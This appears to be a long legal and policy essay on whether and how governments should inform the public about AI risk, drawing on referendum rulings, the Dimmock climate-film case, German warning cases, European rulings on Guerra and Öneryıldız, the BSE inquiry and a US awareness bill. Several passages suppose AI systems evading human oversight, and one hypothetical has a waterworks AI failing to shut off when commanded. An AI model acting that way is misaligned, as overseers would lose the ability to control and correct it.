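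The line between information and campaigning has remained hard to enforce. In 2012, two days before a referendum on children's rights, the Irish Supreme Court found that significant passages of the government's information booklet and website broke the McKenna rule, according to legalblog.ie's *The Executive*. When Salinas, California, faced a vote on repealing one of its taxes, the city published the services it planned to cut if the repeal passed. In *Vargas v. City of Salinas* (2009), the Supreme Court of California restated the distinction from *Stanson* and accepted the material as information. According to a commentary by the news site CalMatters, local officials now hire campaign firms to produce "information" that is really "ill-disguised advocacy".

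Suppose Californians voted on a measure to halt the training of the largest AI systems. A state agency that listed only the jobs that would be lost, or only the accidents the halt might prevent, would fail Brennan's requirement to give the good and bad consequences together. But a court might well allow the list if it was accurate and its tone was calm.

The rule has a drawback even when it works. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Nice treaty in 2001, and The Irish Times' *McKenna judgment was mistaken and was also central to Nice rejection* argued that the ruling was the dominant cause. That is one contributor's opinion about a defeat with many possible explanations. Still, a rule that keeps public money out of a campaign leaves campaign spending to those with private money, and in a vote on AI the technology companies would have a great deal of it.

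### Disputes that never reach a ballot

Few official messages about AI concern a referendum, and the California courts have treated the absence of a public vote as an important difference. After *Stanson*, taxpayers challenged a state commission that had spent public money promoting the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed US constitutional ban on sex discrimination (*Miller v. Miller*, California Court of Appeal, 1978). In later litigation over the commission, an appeal court pointed out that government speech had not entered a controversy "submitted to a vote of the people" (passage reproduced by the legal-research company Alexi).

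Germany is stricter about what the government says about political parties. In 2015 the education minister, Johanna Wanka, used her ministry's website to call for a "red card" against the Alternative for Germany, a right-wing party that was planning a rally. *Urteil des Zweiten Senats vom 27. Februar 2018* (2018), a Federal Constitutional Court ruling, held that the state must respect parties' equal chances even outside election campaigns, and that official criticism that could deter people from attending a party's event interferes with those equal chances. The government may answer criticism of its policies factually, but it may not retaliate in kind. A German minister could therefore publish the evidence against an opposition party's claims about AI, but probably could not use the ministry's website to accuse that party of stoking panic.

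The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein would extend the restriction to political disputes in general. He would let a government fund a single viewpoint only in limited programmes that take no side in a current political debate, such as a campaign against smoking or one for democracy. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, gave three reasons for allowing the campaign against smoking: people can verify the answers, most of society already accepts them, and one side of the debate appears to do great harm.

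A government warning about voice-cloning scams would easily pass Kagan's test. A campaign built on a confident forecast that AI will escape control, or that it won't, would fail the first two parts, because nobody can check it in advance and there is no general agreement on it. The third part would be little help, because each side accuses the other of doing great harm.

Abner Greene discusses both proposals in *Government Speech on Unsettled Issues* (2001) but rejects them. He accepts that a government looks partial and stirs up trouble when it speaks on a contested question, but he denies that this makes it wrong to speak. Like other defenders of official advocacy, he argues that the government's opponents stay free to reply. He adds that official speech may enliven the debate.

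Greene also thinks the restriction rests on a naive picture of government as only voicing what everyone already agrees on. Governments take part in disputes, and their speech can do some good. It can supply information that the market would not, or express people's considered wishes, as when a smoker supports health warnings. It can also shift social norms that individuals would struggle to change alone. A government that holds a view about its citizens' good may even owe it to them to say so. Greene also asks why, if free speech rests on trusting people to tell good arguments from bad ones, the same people can't be trusted with the government's arguments.

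Greene would draw the line at monopoly and coercion. He also objects to "ventriloquism", his word for official speech that hides its source, though he doesn't think concealment alone should make a programme unconstitutional. Within those limits, he doesn't mind if authorities disagree. In his 2013 reply to the legal scholar Nelson Tebbe, he uses the example of sex education. One local government may teach teenagers about condoms, another may praise abstinence, and others may do both or neither.

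Greene's constitutional argument is the stronger one, because judges who had to decide which questions about AI were "settled" would end up ruling on the science. But he is mostly answering the charge that official advocacy silences people. The taxpayers in *Stanson* and *McKenna* objected instead to paying for the other side's campaign and getting nothing for their own, and their freedom to speak doesn't answer that objection.

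Part of Greene's article does support a modest kind of balance. He draws on the scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that messages persuade better when they seem uncontested, which tempts governments to present a disputed policy as science. Greene thinks officials should resist this temptation, even if they persuade fewer people. He also discusses a labour case in which Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that an agency may not "disguise policymaking as factfinding". An agency would be doing this if it announced that "the science shows that AI development must slow down", or speed up. By Greene's argument, the agency may take the side it likes but should admit that the question is open.

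### A climate film in English schools

Schools are a harder case for Greene than advertising, because pupils can't easily walk away or answer back. In February 2007 the British government announced that it would send *An Inconvenient Truth*, former US vice-president Al Gore's film about climate change, to every state secondary school in England. Stuart Dimmock, a father and school governor, asked the High Court to declare this unlawful. The Education Act 1996 requires schools to forbid the promotion of "partisan political views" in teaching, and to offer pupils "a balanced presentation of opposing views" on political issues.

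In *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (2007), Mr Justice Burton of the High Court held that "balanced" means "nothing more than fair and dispassionate", rejecting the argument by Dimmock's barrister that it meant equal airtime. He borrowed a comparison with a trial judge, who sums up both cases for the jury but need not make a weak one sound strong. The Act therefore did not require teachers to stay neutral between most of the world's climate scientists and a few dissenters.

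Burton accepted that the film's four main scientific claims had strong support, including the claim that human emissions cause most climate change. But he found nine points on which Gore went beyond the evidence or the scientific consensus. The film showed the sea rising by up to seven metres as though this might happen soon, when the consensus was that it would take millennia. Gore also said that people from Pacific islands had been forced to evacuate to New Zealand, but there was no evidence that any had.

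The department's original notes for teachers corrected none of this. They suggested guest speakers only from organisations that agreed with Gore, and an official leaflet had described influencing children's opinions as crucial. Burton concluded that the department would have broken the law if it had not changed the notes. During the case, it rewrote them to mark the nine points and remind teachers not to promote any particular political response to climate change, and it agreed to send every school a printed copy. Burton therefore let the film stay in schools. The legal blog Head of Legal called the judgment "an unfortunate exercise in micromanagement of education policy and teaching".

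The criticism has some force, since few teachers want a judge to edit their lesson notes. But the ruling offers a workable way to handle a persuasive film about AI. A ministry could send schools a frightening documentary about machines that deceive their makers, or a technology company's cheerful film about robot nurses, as long as it marked where the film went beyond the evidence and kept the science separate from the politics. Finding a standard to judge the film against would be harder than in *Dimmock*, where both sides were willing to treat a report by the UN's climate panel as the scientific consensus. Experts on AI disagree far more about the chance of losing control of it, so notes on that question would have to set out a range of opinion, whereas the climate notes could simply correct an error.

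### Warnings about wine and a religious movement

Adults also need protection from careless official warnings, particularly when the state names someone. Germany's highest court decided two cases about such warnings in 2002.

In the first, known as *Glykol*, the federal government learned in 1985 that some wines on sale contained diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze, and published a list of the affected wines and their bottlers. According to *Between Law and Necessity*, a commentary on the case, the government also wanted to reassure the public and save the wine trade from collapse. The list served as both a warning and a reassurance, since any wine not on it looked safer. Two firms on the list complained that they had lost sales because of it.

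The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in its *Order of the First Senate of 26 June 2002* (2002) and set conditions for official information about products. The government must act within its responsibilities, get the facts right and state them objectively, without disparaging anyone. If the facts are uncertain, it may still warn the public where the public interest calls for it, but only after investigating as carefully as circumstances allow, and it should say what remains uncertain. It must correct anything that turns out to be wrong and still matters. It may not use a warning as a substitute for a ban to escape the legal conditions for imposing one.

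The court reasoned that the state can act as a counterweight because much of what the public hears comes from interested parties, and private speakers may be too weak to correct the bias. This applies well to AI, because companies that sell AI systems also run many of the tests of those systems and publish the results. Under the *Glykol* conditions, a government could name a system that had failed a safety test, or announce that one had passed, if it described the test accurately and said what the result left open.

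The Federal Constitutional Court's other *Order of the First Senate of 26 June 2002* concerned the followers of the Indian mystic Rajneesh Chandra Mohan, later called Osho. Between 1979 and 1984 the German government had described groups like theirs in parliamentary answers, a report and a speech. The court allowed the words "sect", "youth religion", "youth sect" and "psychosect", which it considered ordinary usage at the time. It did not allow "destructive" or "pseudoreligious", or the accusation that the groups manipulated their members. It held that the state may criticise a religious movement in public, but only with restraint and without defaming or misrepresenting it.

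That protection comes from freedom of religion and ideology, and an opinion about the odds of an AI disaster is neither a religion nor an ideology. The *Osho* distinction between describing people and showing contempt for them is still useful. An official could call a group "campaigners for a pause in AI development" or "advocates of faster development" without passing judgement on it. "Doomsday cult" and "industry shills" would show contempt, as "pseudoreligious" did.

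Neither German decision required the government to publish the other side's case. The list of wines containing antifreeze did not have to include a statement from the bottlers. Accuracy and restraint seem to be enough for a warning about an established fact. A message that goes on to make a forecast or discuss a policy also needs to include opposing views.

### Rules for officials in Washington and London

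Few disputes over official messages reach a court, so the rules that officials apply to themselves matter more from day to day. Since 1951, US spending laws have banned the use of money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised, but Congress has never defined the phrase. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, applies the ban to material that inflates an agency's own importance, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda, which conceals its official source.

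Two decisions from 2004 show that the ban requires little balance. In the first, the auditors found notable omissions in the health department's flyer and advertisements about a new law on prescription drugs for older Americans, but no violation. About two months later, they ruled that the department had broken the ban by distributing ready-made television news segments without disclosing to viewers who had produced them. An American agency may thus give a one-sided account as long as it identifies itself as the source and keeps party politics out. A government website that did so would very probably be allowed to predict either a golden age of AI or a disaster.

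British guidance is stricter on paper. Under the propriety rules of the Government Communication Service, the civil service's communications profession, official publicity should concern the government's responsibilities, be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical", avoid any appearance of party politics, and justify its cost. An advertisement saying that AI "will transform every life for the better" or that it "threatens us all" would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

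In practice the rules leave room for advocacy. In April 2016 the British government spent about £9.3 million on a leaflet, sent to every household, that recommended voting to remain in the European Union. The same leaflet would have been unconstitutional in Ireland, but in Britain a separate law bars such publications only in the last 28 days before a referendum, and the leaflet went out before then.

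### A proposed American campaign about AI

A bill in the US Congress would legally require an official information campaign about AI. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed that Congress consider such a campaign, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill the following month, according to Nextgov's *Bill would require Commerce to launch AI public awareness campaign*. A Senate committee sent the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2024) to the full Senate with an amendment that December, but it expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The senators introduced S. 1699, a bill with the same name, on 8 May 2025. The U.S. Congress entry for the bill's text records its introduction and referral to the Senate commerce committee. It will also expire unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress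 ends in early January 2027.

The *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to start a campaign on television, radio and the internet. The campaign would explain where people encounter AI in daily life, what AI products can and can't do, and what legal rights people have. It would also teach people to recognise deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and protect their personal data, with special help for groups that scammers target, such as older people. It would run for at most five years and receive no additional funding.

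The bill's long title refers to information on "the benefits of, risks relating to, and the prevalence of artificial intelligence". The sections that would bind the Secretary mention prevalence and consumer literacy but don't use the words "benefits" or "risks". They cover some dangers, chiefly fraud, but not discrimination by automated systems, loss of control or other catastrophes. The campaign would have to tell people about job opportunities in AI, but would not have to tell them about jobs that AI might eliminate.

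No clause requires the material to be balanced, to state uncertainties, or to say where experts disagree. The Secretary would have to consult a "variety of stakeholders", including researchers, community organisations and AI developers, but would not have to consult anyone critical of the technology.

*Stanson* would not bar the campaign, because it has nothing to do with an election and Congress would have expressly authorised it. That authorisation would also keep it from breaching the ban on unauthorised publicity. The campaign does less well by Brennan's standard, under which official information should give the bad consequences along with the good. By the standard of *Glykol*, the bill's one merit is that it requires a yearly update that takes account of new products and new consumer concerns. It includes no duty to check facts or admit doubt.

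The bill's measures of success are also weak. The Secretary must track the audience's reach, engagement, satisfaction with the materials and "adoption of best practices". "Best practices" mostly means habits such as protecting data and spotting fakes, so this measure doesn't reward the government for getting people to use more AI. But none of the four measures whether people understand AI more accurately afterwards. A slick or gripping campaign could score well on the first three even if it gave viewers a false sense of security or terrified them. The Secretary may add other measures, and an obvious one would be to test what people know before and after the campaign.

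In *Young, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Raise Awareness, Boost Public Trust*, the Office of Senator Todd Young presented the bill as a way to "boost public trust" in AI. Among the sponsors, Young wanted people to know how to "maximize the use of" AI, and Senator Mike Rounds spoke of keeping America ahead in AI development and adoption. Schatz and Senator Mark Kelly gave the risks as much weight as the benefits.

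Trust is an awkward goal for an information campaign, because accurate information might reduce it. If a survey found that viewers trusted AI less after learning how often chatbots invent facts, the campaign would have informed them but missed its sponsors' goal, and officials would be tempted to drop the lesson. A bill to "raise awareness and reduce public trust" would create the opposite temptation, and most people would recognise it as a campaign against AI. The sponsors' phrase about trust appears in the press release but not in the bill, so it would not bind the Secretary. But Burton treated the British government's talk of influencing children as evidence of the film's purpose, and a critic could fairly treat this press release the same way.

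The omission of loss of control is easier to defend, because the bill is for consumers, who can learn to hang up on a cloned voice but can do little themselves about an AI system that its developers can't control. The bill is reasonable as a guide to using AI products, but its long title describes an account of the benefits and risks of AI, and such an account would need to include much more of what citizens need to judge AI policy. Congress could shorten the title or add a clause requiring the campaign to state the main disagreements fairly.

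### Whether anyone can select facts fairly

Even with such a clause, someone in the commerce department would have to decide which disagreements were the main ones. As Jamal Greene points out, speaking at all means choosing what to say. Suppose an agency has the results of a hundred safety tests and room to describe five. It will alarm readers if it describes five failures and reassure them if it describes five successes. A mixture suggests that AI systems fail about half the time, which may also be wrong.

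This is a good argument against promising a neutral effect or equal space for everything, but it is weaker against fairness in Burton's sense. A trial judge also has to choose which evidence to mention, and appeal courts can still tell a fair summing-up from a loaded one. The agency could decide how to select results before it sees them, for instance by describing the five most widely used systems, and could publish all hundred results so anyone can check. This would make it harder for the agency to tailor its choices to a conclusion.

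Officials can also publish arguments written by others. The Supreme Court of California noted in *Stanson* that the law provides for an argument in favour of each ballot measure, an argument against it, and an impartial analysis before the vote. In an official guide to AI, the agency could likewise report observed facts and the range of expert forecasts in its own voice, and let advocates of different policies make their own case.

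A government that published a guide with essays by advocates would still have to choose the advocates. A guide with one essay by someone who fears extinction and another by an AI company would leave out people who worry mainly about biased hiring software and people who think the benefits are as exaggerated as the dangers. Ireland tried something similar in 1998, when it created an independent commission to give voters the arguments for and against each referendum proposal. In 2001 parliament took that task away, leaving the commission to explain what the proposal meant.

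These methods also take time. The British education department had months to correct its notes on a film about a slow-moving danger. A government that had just learned of an AI system spreading beyond its operators' control could not wait for two panels of advocates to agree on the wording of a leaflet. Denham allowed for this in *McKenna*, writing that her decision did not affect the government's right and duty to deal with "unforeseen matters and emergencies".

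## The view that a government must warn of grave danger

Mrs Justice Denham's exception for emergencies matters most when people could die. If officials learn that a dam is cracking, they have to warn the people who live below it. They would fail those people by saying nothing, or by printing the engineer's calculations beside a statement from the dam's owner and leaving readers to choose. Supporters of a duty to warn argue that a government with good evidence that AI threatens lives must likewise say so plainly, even if many citizens disagree.

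Supporters argue that governments often learn of a danger before the public does, because officials inspect factories, receive secret intelligence and test AI systems that the public cannot yet use. Governments also ask citizens to leave much of their protection to the state. On this view, a government that then keeps quiet about a danger lets people down, even if its silence looks neutral. Silence also fails to respect people's ability to reason, since they cannot reason about a danger they have never heard of. Mill opposed letting any government choose which arguments people hear, and he also thought officials should warn a traveller about a bridge that might be unsafe and then let him decide whether to cross.

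The duty can also require officials to reassure people. If officials have good evidence that a widely feared danger isn't real, people who give up their jobs or homes to escape it have a claim to be told.

### A factory and a rubbish tip

European human rights law contains a duty of this kind. In *Case of Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), forty residents of Manfredonia complained to the European Court of Human Rights about a chemical factory roughly a kilometre from their homes. In 1976 a tower at the factory exploded and released several tonnes of liquid containing arsenic trioxide, and 150 people went to hospital with acute arsenic poisoning. Italy classified the factory as high-risk in 1988. A decree that year required the mayor and the prefect, who represents the national government locally, to tell residents about the hazards and what to do in an accident.

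The factory submitted a safety report in July 1989, the prefect drew up an emergency plan in 1992, and two ministries adopted conclusions on the safety report in September 1993. Officials had still not passed the information on to residents when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994.

The residents first relied on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information. Italy replied that a duty to supply information would be "extremely difficult to implement", because someone would have to decide when, how and to whom to disclose it. The court held by eighteen votes to two that Article 10 didn't apply. The article stops a state from blocking information that others are willing to give, but it did not oblige Italy to collect and spread information itself. The court held unanimously that Italy had breached Article 8, which protects private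 and family life, because residents had lacked "essential information" for judging the risk of staying in the town. The duty to inform therefore came from the state's duty to protect people in their homes, so a person who was merely curious about a factory could not rely on it.

*Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) extended the public's right to information to threats to life. Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with twelve relatives in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul's Ümraniye district. In May 1991 court-appointed experts reported that the rotting waste produced methane, that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion, and that homes stood fifty metres from the refuse. Four councils received the report that month. Three of them applied to have it set aside, complaining that it had been drawn up without their knowledge, and then let the matter drop. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded.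 The refuse buried about ten homes and killed thirty-nine people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. The district council told the press a month later that it had known of the danger and was "expecting it".

The court found that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to people living near the tip. They had to take the practical steps needed to protect those people, and the court suggested an affordable gas-extraction system. Turkey could not show that it had given residents any information to help them judge the danger, but the court added that information alone would not have been enough. It applied a similar standard in *Case of Locascia and Others v. Italy* (2023). There, the authorities had told residents about the risks of living in a polluted area but had let the pollution continue, and the court ruled against Italy. By this reasoning, a government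 that has the power to make a dangerous AI system safer would not meet its duty just by warning the public.

### Applying the duty to a disputed danger

Neither judgment obliges a government to announce that AI may escape human control. The danger at Ümraniye came from a rubbish tip that the authorities had set up themselves. Its cause and location were known, and officials could easily have warned the people at risk in person. By contrast, private companies build the most advanced AI, the systems most likely to escape control may not exist yet, and experts disagree about how likely such an escape is. The court also refused to place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on authorities and allowed them wide discretion in difficult technical matters.

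The duty would apply more directly to a danger that officials had already found. Suppose a ministry's tests showed that the AI system running a city's waterworks sometimes failed to shut off a contaminated supply when commanded to. Officials would know the fault and who was at risk, and those people could boil their water. A government that withheld the results would be in much the same position as Italy in *Guerra*.

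*Öneryıldız* is also useful where the danger is disputed. Turkey argued that the experts' report had caused a quarrel between councils and had never counted as evidence in Turkish courts. The European judges thought the councils' challenge looked like a conflict over powers or a delaying tactic, and noted that no court had ever declared the report invalid. A government therefore can't escape the duty to warn just by finding someone who disagrees. It has to examine the reasons for the disagreement. Researchers who doubt that AI will escape control and publish their reasons deserve more weight than the councils' lawyers, who gave no evidence that the tip was safe.

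Another difference is that people near a factory can move away from the danger, which people who fear losing control of AI cannot do. A decision to build more powerful AI would expose everyone, whereas Mill's traveller risks only his own life on the bridge. An official warning about AI is mainly useful to people as voters, who can press for rules, or as managers of the businesses and hospitals that AI might disrupt. This weakens the comparison with *Guerra*, which was about households judging their own risk, but it gives the warning a democratic purpose.

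### Equal space for unequal evidence

Suppose Istanbul's authorities had sent the residents of Ümraniye a leaflet in 1991 that gave half its space to the experts' report and half to the councils' objections. Everything in it could have been true, but a resident with no training in chemistry would probably have concluded that the danger was about as likely to be imaginary as real. The balance would have been false, because the experts had explained how the tip could explode and the councils had complained about procedure.

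A familiar example is news coverage of climate change. For years, many reports paired a scientist who said that people were warming the planet with someone who denied it, long after most climate scientists had accepted the evidence. Critics of the practice argue that readers who can't check the evidence judge the strength of each side by how much space it gets. Equal space also rewards prolonging a dispute. If objections get half the space in a leaflet even when no reasons are given for them, a company that sells a dangerous product can keep that space by continuing to object.

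Mr Justice Burton held in the case about Al Gore's film that being fair doesn't mean making a weak case sound strong. A better leaflet for Ümraniye would have said that experts had found a risk of explosion at the tip, and that three councils had challenged their report without showing that the tip was safe.

People who are sure that AI will escape control and people who are sure it won't can each accuse an official guide of false balance for giving the other side too much space. The charge is often hard to prove. Before agreeing with either side, an agency has to be able to tell whose evidence is better, which it can usually do for test results but seldom for forecasts.

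Telling the public that experts disagree can be misleading even when it is true. If half the engineers who inspect a bridge put the chance of collapse this year at 1 per cent and the other half put it at 20 per cent, a sign saying that engineers disagree about whether the bridge is safe would be misleading, because almost anyone would close a bridge at either figure. Officials who describe a dispute about AI should therefore include each side's estimate.

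### How British ministers reassured people about beef

Britain's response to bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", shows the harm that official reassurance can do. This fatal brain disease spread among British cattle in the 1980s. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that conclusion was wrong. The government banned from human food the parts of the cow most likely to be infectious.

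In 1990 a cat developed a disease similar to BSE, raising the fear that BSE could spread in ways that scrapie, a related and long-familiar disease of sheep, could not. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, responded that beef was safe. The later public inquiry, as quoted in the Telegraph, criticised him for avoiding the question raised by the cat and for not explaining that he thought beef safe only because the risky parts were being removed. It said his statement was "likely to give false reassurance" about whether people could catch BSE.

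Acheson's successor, Kenneth Calman, repeated the assurance in 1993, according to The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic*. By then Britain had confirmed 100,000 cases in cattle. The BBC's *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reported that Stephen Dorrell, a Conservative health secretary, had said there was "no conceivable risk from beef" and later called the statement a mistake. In 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that exposure to BSE was the best explanation for a new human brain disease, variant CJD. Its first known victim, Stephen Churchill, had died the year before, aged 19.

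The BSE Inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) counted more than 80 people dead or thought to be dying, most of them young. The inquiry found that ministers and officials had believed the risk to be remote and had been "preoccupied" with preventing alarm, according to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*. They had repeatedly called beef safe without explaining that BSE might pass to humans, but the inquiry did not accuse the government of lying. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* reported that the government had also wanted to protect beef exports, and that the inquiry described its policy as "sedation".

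The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The public had felt betrayed when the truth came out. According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry recommended that governments take reasonable precautions and be open about risks to people even when those risks seem unlikely.

Acheson's statement is the most useful part of the story for AI, because he may have believed every word of it. His mistake was leaving out the condition it depended on. An official makes the same mistake by calling an AI system safe when they mean that it is safe as long as a filter catches dangerous requests. People who don't know about the filter won't ask whether it works.

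The BSE case supports candour about an uncertain danger more than it supports alarm. Variant CJD has killed about 180 people in Britain, far fewer than the worst forecasts of the late 1990s, so a minister who had confidently predicted mass deaths would also have been wrong. In 1990 the government could have said that it thought beef was safe because of the ban, that it didn't know whether people could catch BSE, and that the consequences would be grave if they could. The case also can't show how often official reassurance goes wrong, because BSE is well known for having turned out badly, while reassurances that prove correct don't get a public inquiry.

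### Burnham's warning

British officials have recently warned about the dangers of AI. Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, used an annual lecture to warn of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", as a peer reminded the House of Lords in January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham went much further, telling a parliamentary committee that AI companies were approaching the point where AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might be unable to understand or control.

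Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, and had it published the same day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he read its main conclusion to the committee. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also saw "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham added that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, also published that day, says there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

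Burnham came close to doing what the BSE inquiry asked for. He passed on the experts' doubts along with their fears and gave the public the document behind his statement. The official press release was less cautious. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, first reports him as saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" such a moment, but then quotes him as saying that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". The quotation, which newspapers were most likely to print, leaves out the uncertainty. A government that reassured the public would deserve the same criticism if its experts said that AI was probably controllable and its press office dropped the "probably".

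Burnham also proposes in the statement that the G20 group of large economies agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, independent experts can check developers' safety measures, and the public can be confident that AI is used for good. Developers would also have to disclose the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them. This requirement resembles the Italian rule that made the factory near Manfredonia submit a safety report. That report reached the ministries, but residents never received the information they needed from it, so a compact would have to specify who informs the public, and by when.

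### A "truth campaign" paid for by technology companies

Laroia and Slaiman (2026), two American lawyers, want to warn people about more familiar harms. *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era* draws on their experience as advisers at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. They worry about voice-cloning scams, deepfakes used for bullying, wrongful arrests caused by faulty facial recognition, and dependence on chatbots for company. They argue that most of what the public hears about AI comes from companies with little reason to tell customers to be sceptical. They propose a large public education campaign, lessons in schools, and independent groups that test AI products.

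Dozens of state attorneys general are suing social media companies over the design of their products, and in March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Laroia and Slaiman propose that states use any money they recover to compensate victims first, then put part of it into a "Digital Resilience Fund". Their model is the 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies, part of which paid for the Truth Initiative's campaign against smoking. They contrast their proposal with the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019, none of which the agency could legally spend on educating consumers.

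Paying for the campaign this way would partly answer the complaint in *Stanson* and *McKenna*, because taxpayers who disagreed with the message would not be charged for it directly. They would still lose whatever else the state might have done with the money. The comparison with tobacco is strong for scams and false arrests, which have identifiable victims, but weaker for the claim that chatbots are causing a "sharp decline in critical thinking", for which the article offers no evidence.

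A campaign that warns people about one danger from AI can also unintentionally reassure them about another. Laroia and Slaiman want people to know that chatbots are "predictive text machines" that make mistakes. Someone who learned this might find Burnham's warning hard to believe, because predictive text doesn't sound like something that could build its own successor.

### Objections to official warnings

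Critics say officials may warn too early. A false alarm can ruin honest businesses or delay useful medicines, and people may ignore the next warning. Defenders reply that if officials wait for certainty, people will usually be harmed first. The experts at Ümraniye gave almost two years' notice, whereas British ministers admitted the probable link between BSE and human disease only after people had died of it.

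As a rough rule, an early warning is justified if it would cost less than the damage it would prevent multiplied by the chance that the danger is real. If a warning would cost £10 million to issue and act on, and would prevent £10 billion of damage from a real danger, it is worth issuing when that chance is more than one in a thousand. The damage a warning would prevent may be much less than the damage the danger could do. A minister who frightens people about extinction and gives them nothing to do about it prevents very little. By contrast, the British government's open letter to businesses about AI and cyberattacks told company boards to take charge of their own defences, as Computing reports in *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The letter cost little, and its advice would be useful even if AI improved more slowly than expected.

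The calculation also requires some evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. Without it, anyone could justify any warning by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The *Glykol* conditions, that a government investigate carefully before it warns and be open about any remaining doubt, are a sensible limit.

Warnings can also serve the people who give them. A frightened public may grant a government new powers, and the British government budgeted another £500 million for testing AI and strengthening cyber defences, which benefits the kind of experts who gave the warning. Companies may gain too, since a product that sounds dangerously powerful also sounds valuable. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former British minister, acknowledged claims that talk of catastrophe was "marketing hype" from firms about to sell shares,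 but argued that governments must step in "either way". However, the treaty on superintelligence that he wants would be much less urgent if the talk were mostly hype, so governments first need to find out whether the claims of hype are true.

A better reply comes from Ümraniye. The district council asked for the experts' report because it was preparing to sue the city council and other users of the tip for damages. It therefore had an interest in a frightening report, but the report was right. Reassurance can be just as self-interested, as the concern for beef exports showed. When people have an interest in a claim, that is a reason to check it against the evidence, and the public can do so only if the government publishes that evidence.

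A government sometimes can't publish everything, because an account of how an AI system broke into a computer network could help criminals do the same. The AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive for it to disclose its full methods and research aims. But officials can usually describe a danger without explaining how to cause it. The Italian decree in *Guerra* forbade officials to reveal industrial secrets but still required mayors to tell residents about the hazards and the emergency procedures.

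Secrecy does make it harder to answer the suspicion of self-interest, since people have to take more of the warning on trust. Burnham's proposal for independent checks on developers could help if it also covered the government's claims. Outside experts with security clearance could read the secret results and say publicly whether the results support the warning. They could also check a government's claim that its secret tests had found nothing to worry about.

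## The view that promoting one position holds back the others

Some critics of official advocacy argue that whenever a government promotes one view of AI risk, it holds back rival views, because public attention, public money and official credibility are all limited. On this argument, promoting a view and restricting its rivals are two ways of doing the same thing, since a big enough campaign, like a ban, leaves fewer people hearing the other side. Outside experts can check whether an official message is accurate, but even an accurate message takes up time that people could have spent on other views.

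The US Supreme Court has conceded part of this view. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, a case about family-planning projects, the majority wrote that a programme promoting certain goals "necessarily discourages alternative goals" (quoted in Schiller, 2025, *Covert Coercion*). The Court found this acceptable, because otherwise a great many government programmes would be constitutionally suspect. The critics read the passage as an admission that the government cannot fund one side and remain neutral.

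### What runs short

The economist Herbert Simon observed in 1971 that information uses up its recipients' attention, so a wealth of information creates a shortage of attention. The American legal scholar Tim Wu builds on this in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2017), arguing that free-speech law grew up in the early twentieth century, when few people could publish and judges assumed that readers had time for those who did. Now almost anyone can publish, and the hard part is finding an audience. A government can therefore weaken its critics without acting against them directly, by filling their audience's time with something else, a tactic known as flooding.

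Wu's historical example is the First World War. American judges eventually regretted the imprisonment of people who spoke against the war, and their opinions became the basis of modern free-speech law. Nobody seriously challenged the government's huge propaganda campaign in court, although Wu thinks it probably influenced wartime speech more than the arrests did.

His modern example is China. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. Most of them change the subject by praising the country or the Communist Party's history, rather than arguing with critics. Censorship, by contrast, can draw attention to what the censor wanted to hide. A ministry that wanted to calm people about AI could likewise ignore the warnings and put out a flood of cheerful films about robot surgeons,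 or films of robots going wrong if it wanted to alarm people.

Credibility may be scarcer than attention, because a country usually has only one official body that tests advanced AI. If that body announces that AI will probably escape control, it can't give the same authority to the opposite forecast. A scientist who disagrees has to overcome the body's reputation as well as its evidence. Research money is also limited, so funding one school of thought leaves less for the others, even if officials attach no conditions to it.

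### An example with 200 messages

Suppose that people who expect AI to escape control and people who doubt it each publish 50 messages in a month. The audience has time for 100, so it reads them all. The government then adds 100 messages warning that AI will escape control. If the audience still reads 100, drawn evenly from the 200 now available, it reads only 25 of the doubters' messages. The government has halved the number of their messages that get read without censoring anyone. To get back to 50, the doubters would have to publish another 100 messages, without public money to fund them. If the government had published 100 reassuring messages instead, the worried side would have suffered the same loss.

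If the audience reads everything, the doubters still have all 50 of their messages read, even though their share of the debate has fallen from a half to a quarter. If the audience reads only 150 of the 200 messages, the doubters have 37 or 38 of theirs read. The loss of readers therefore depends on whether people read more as the number of messages grows.
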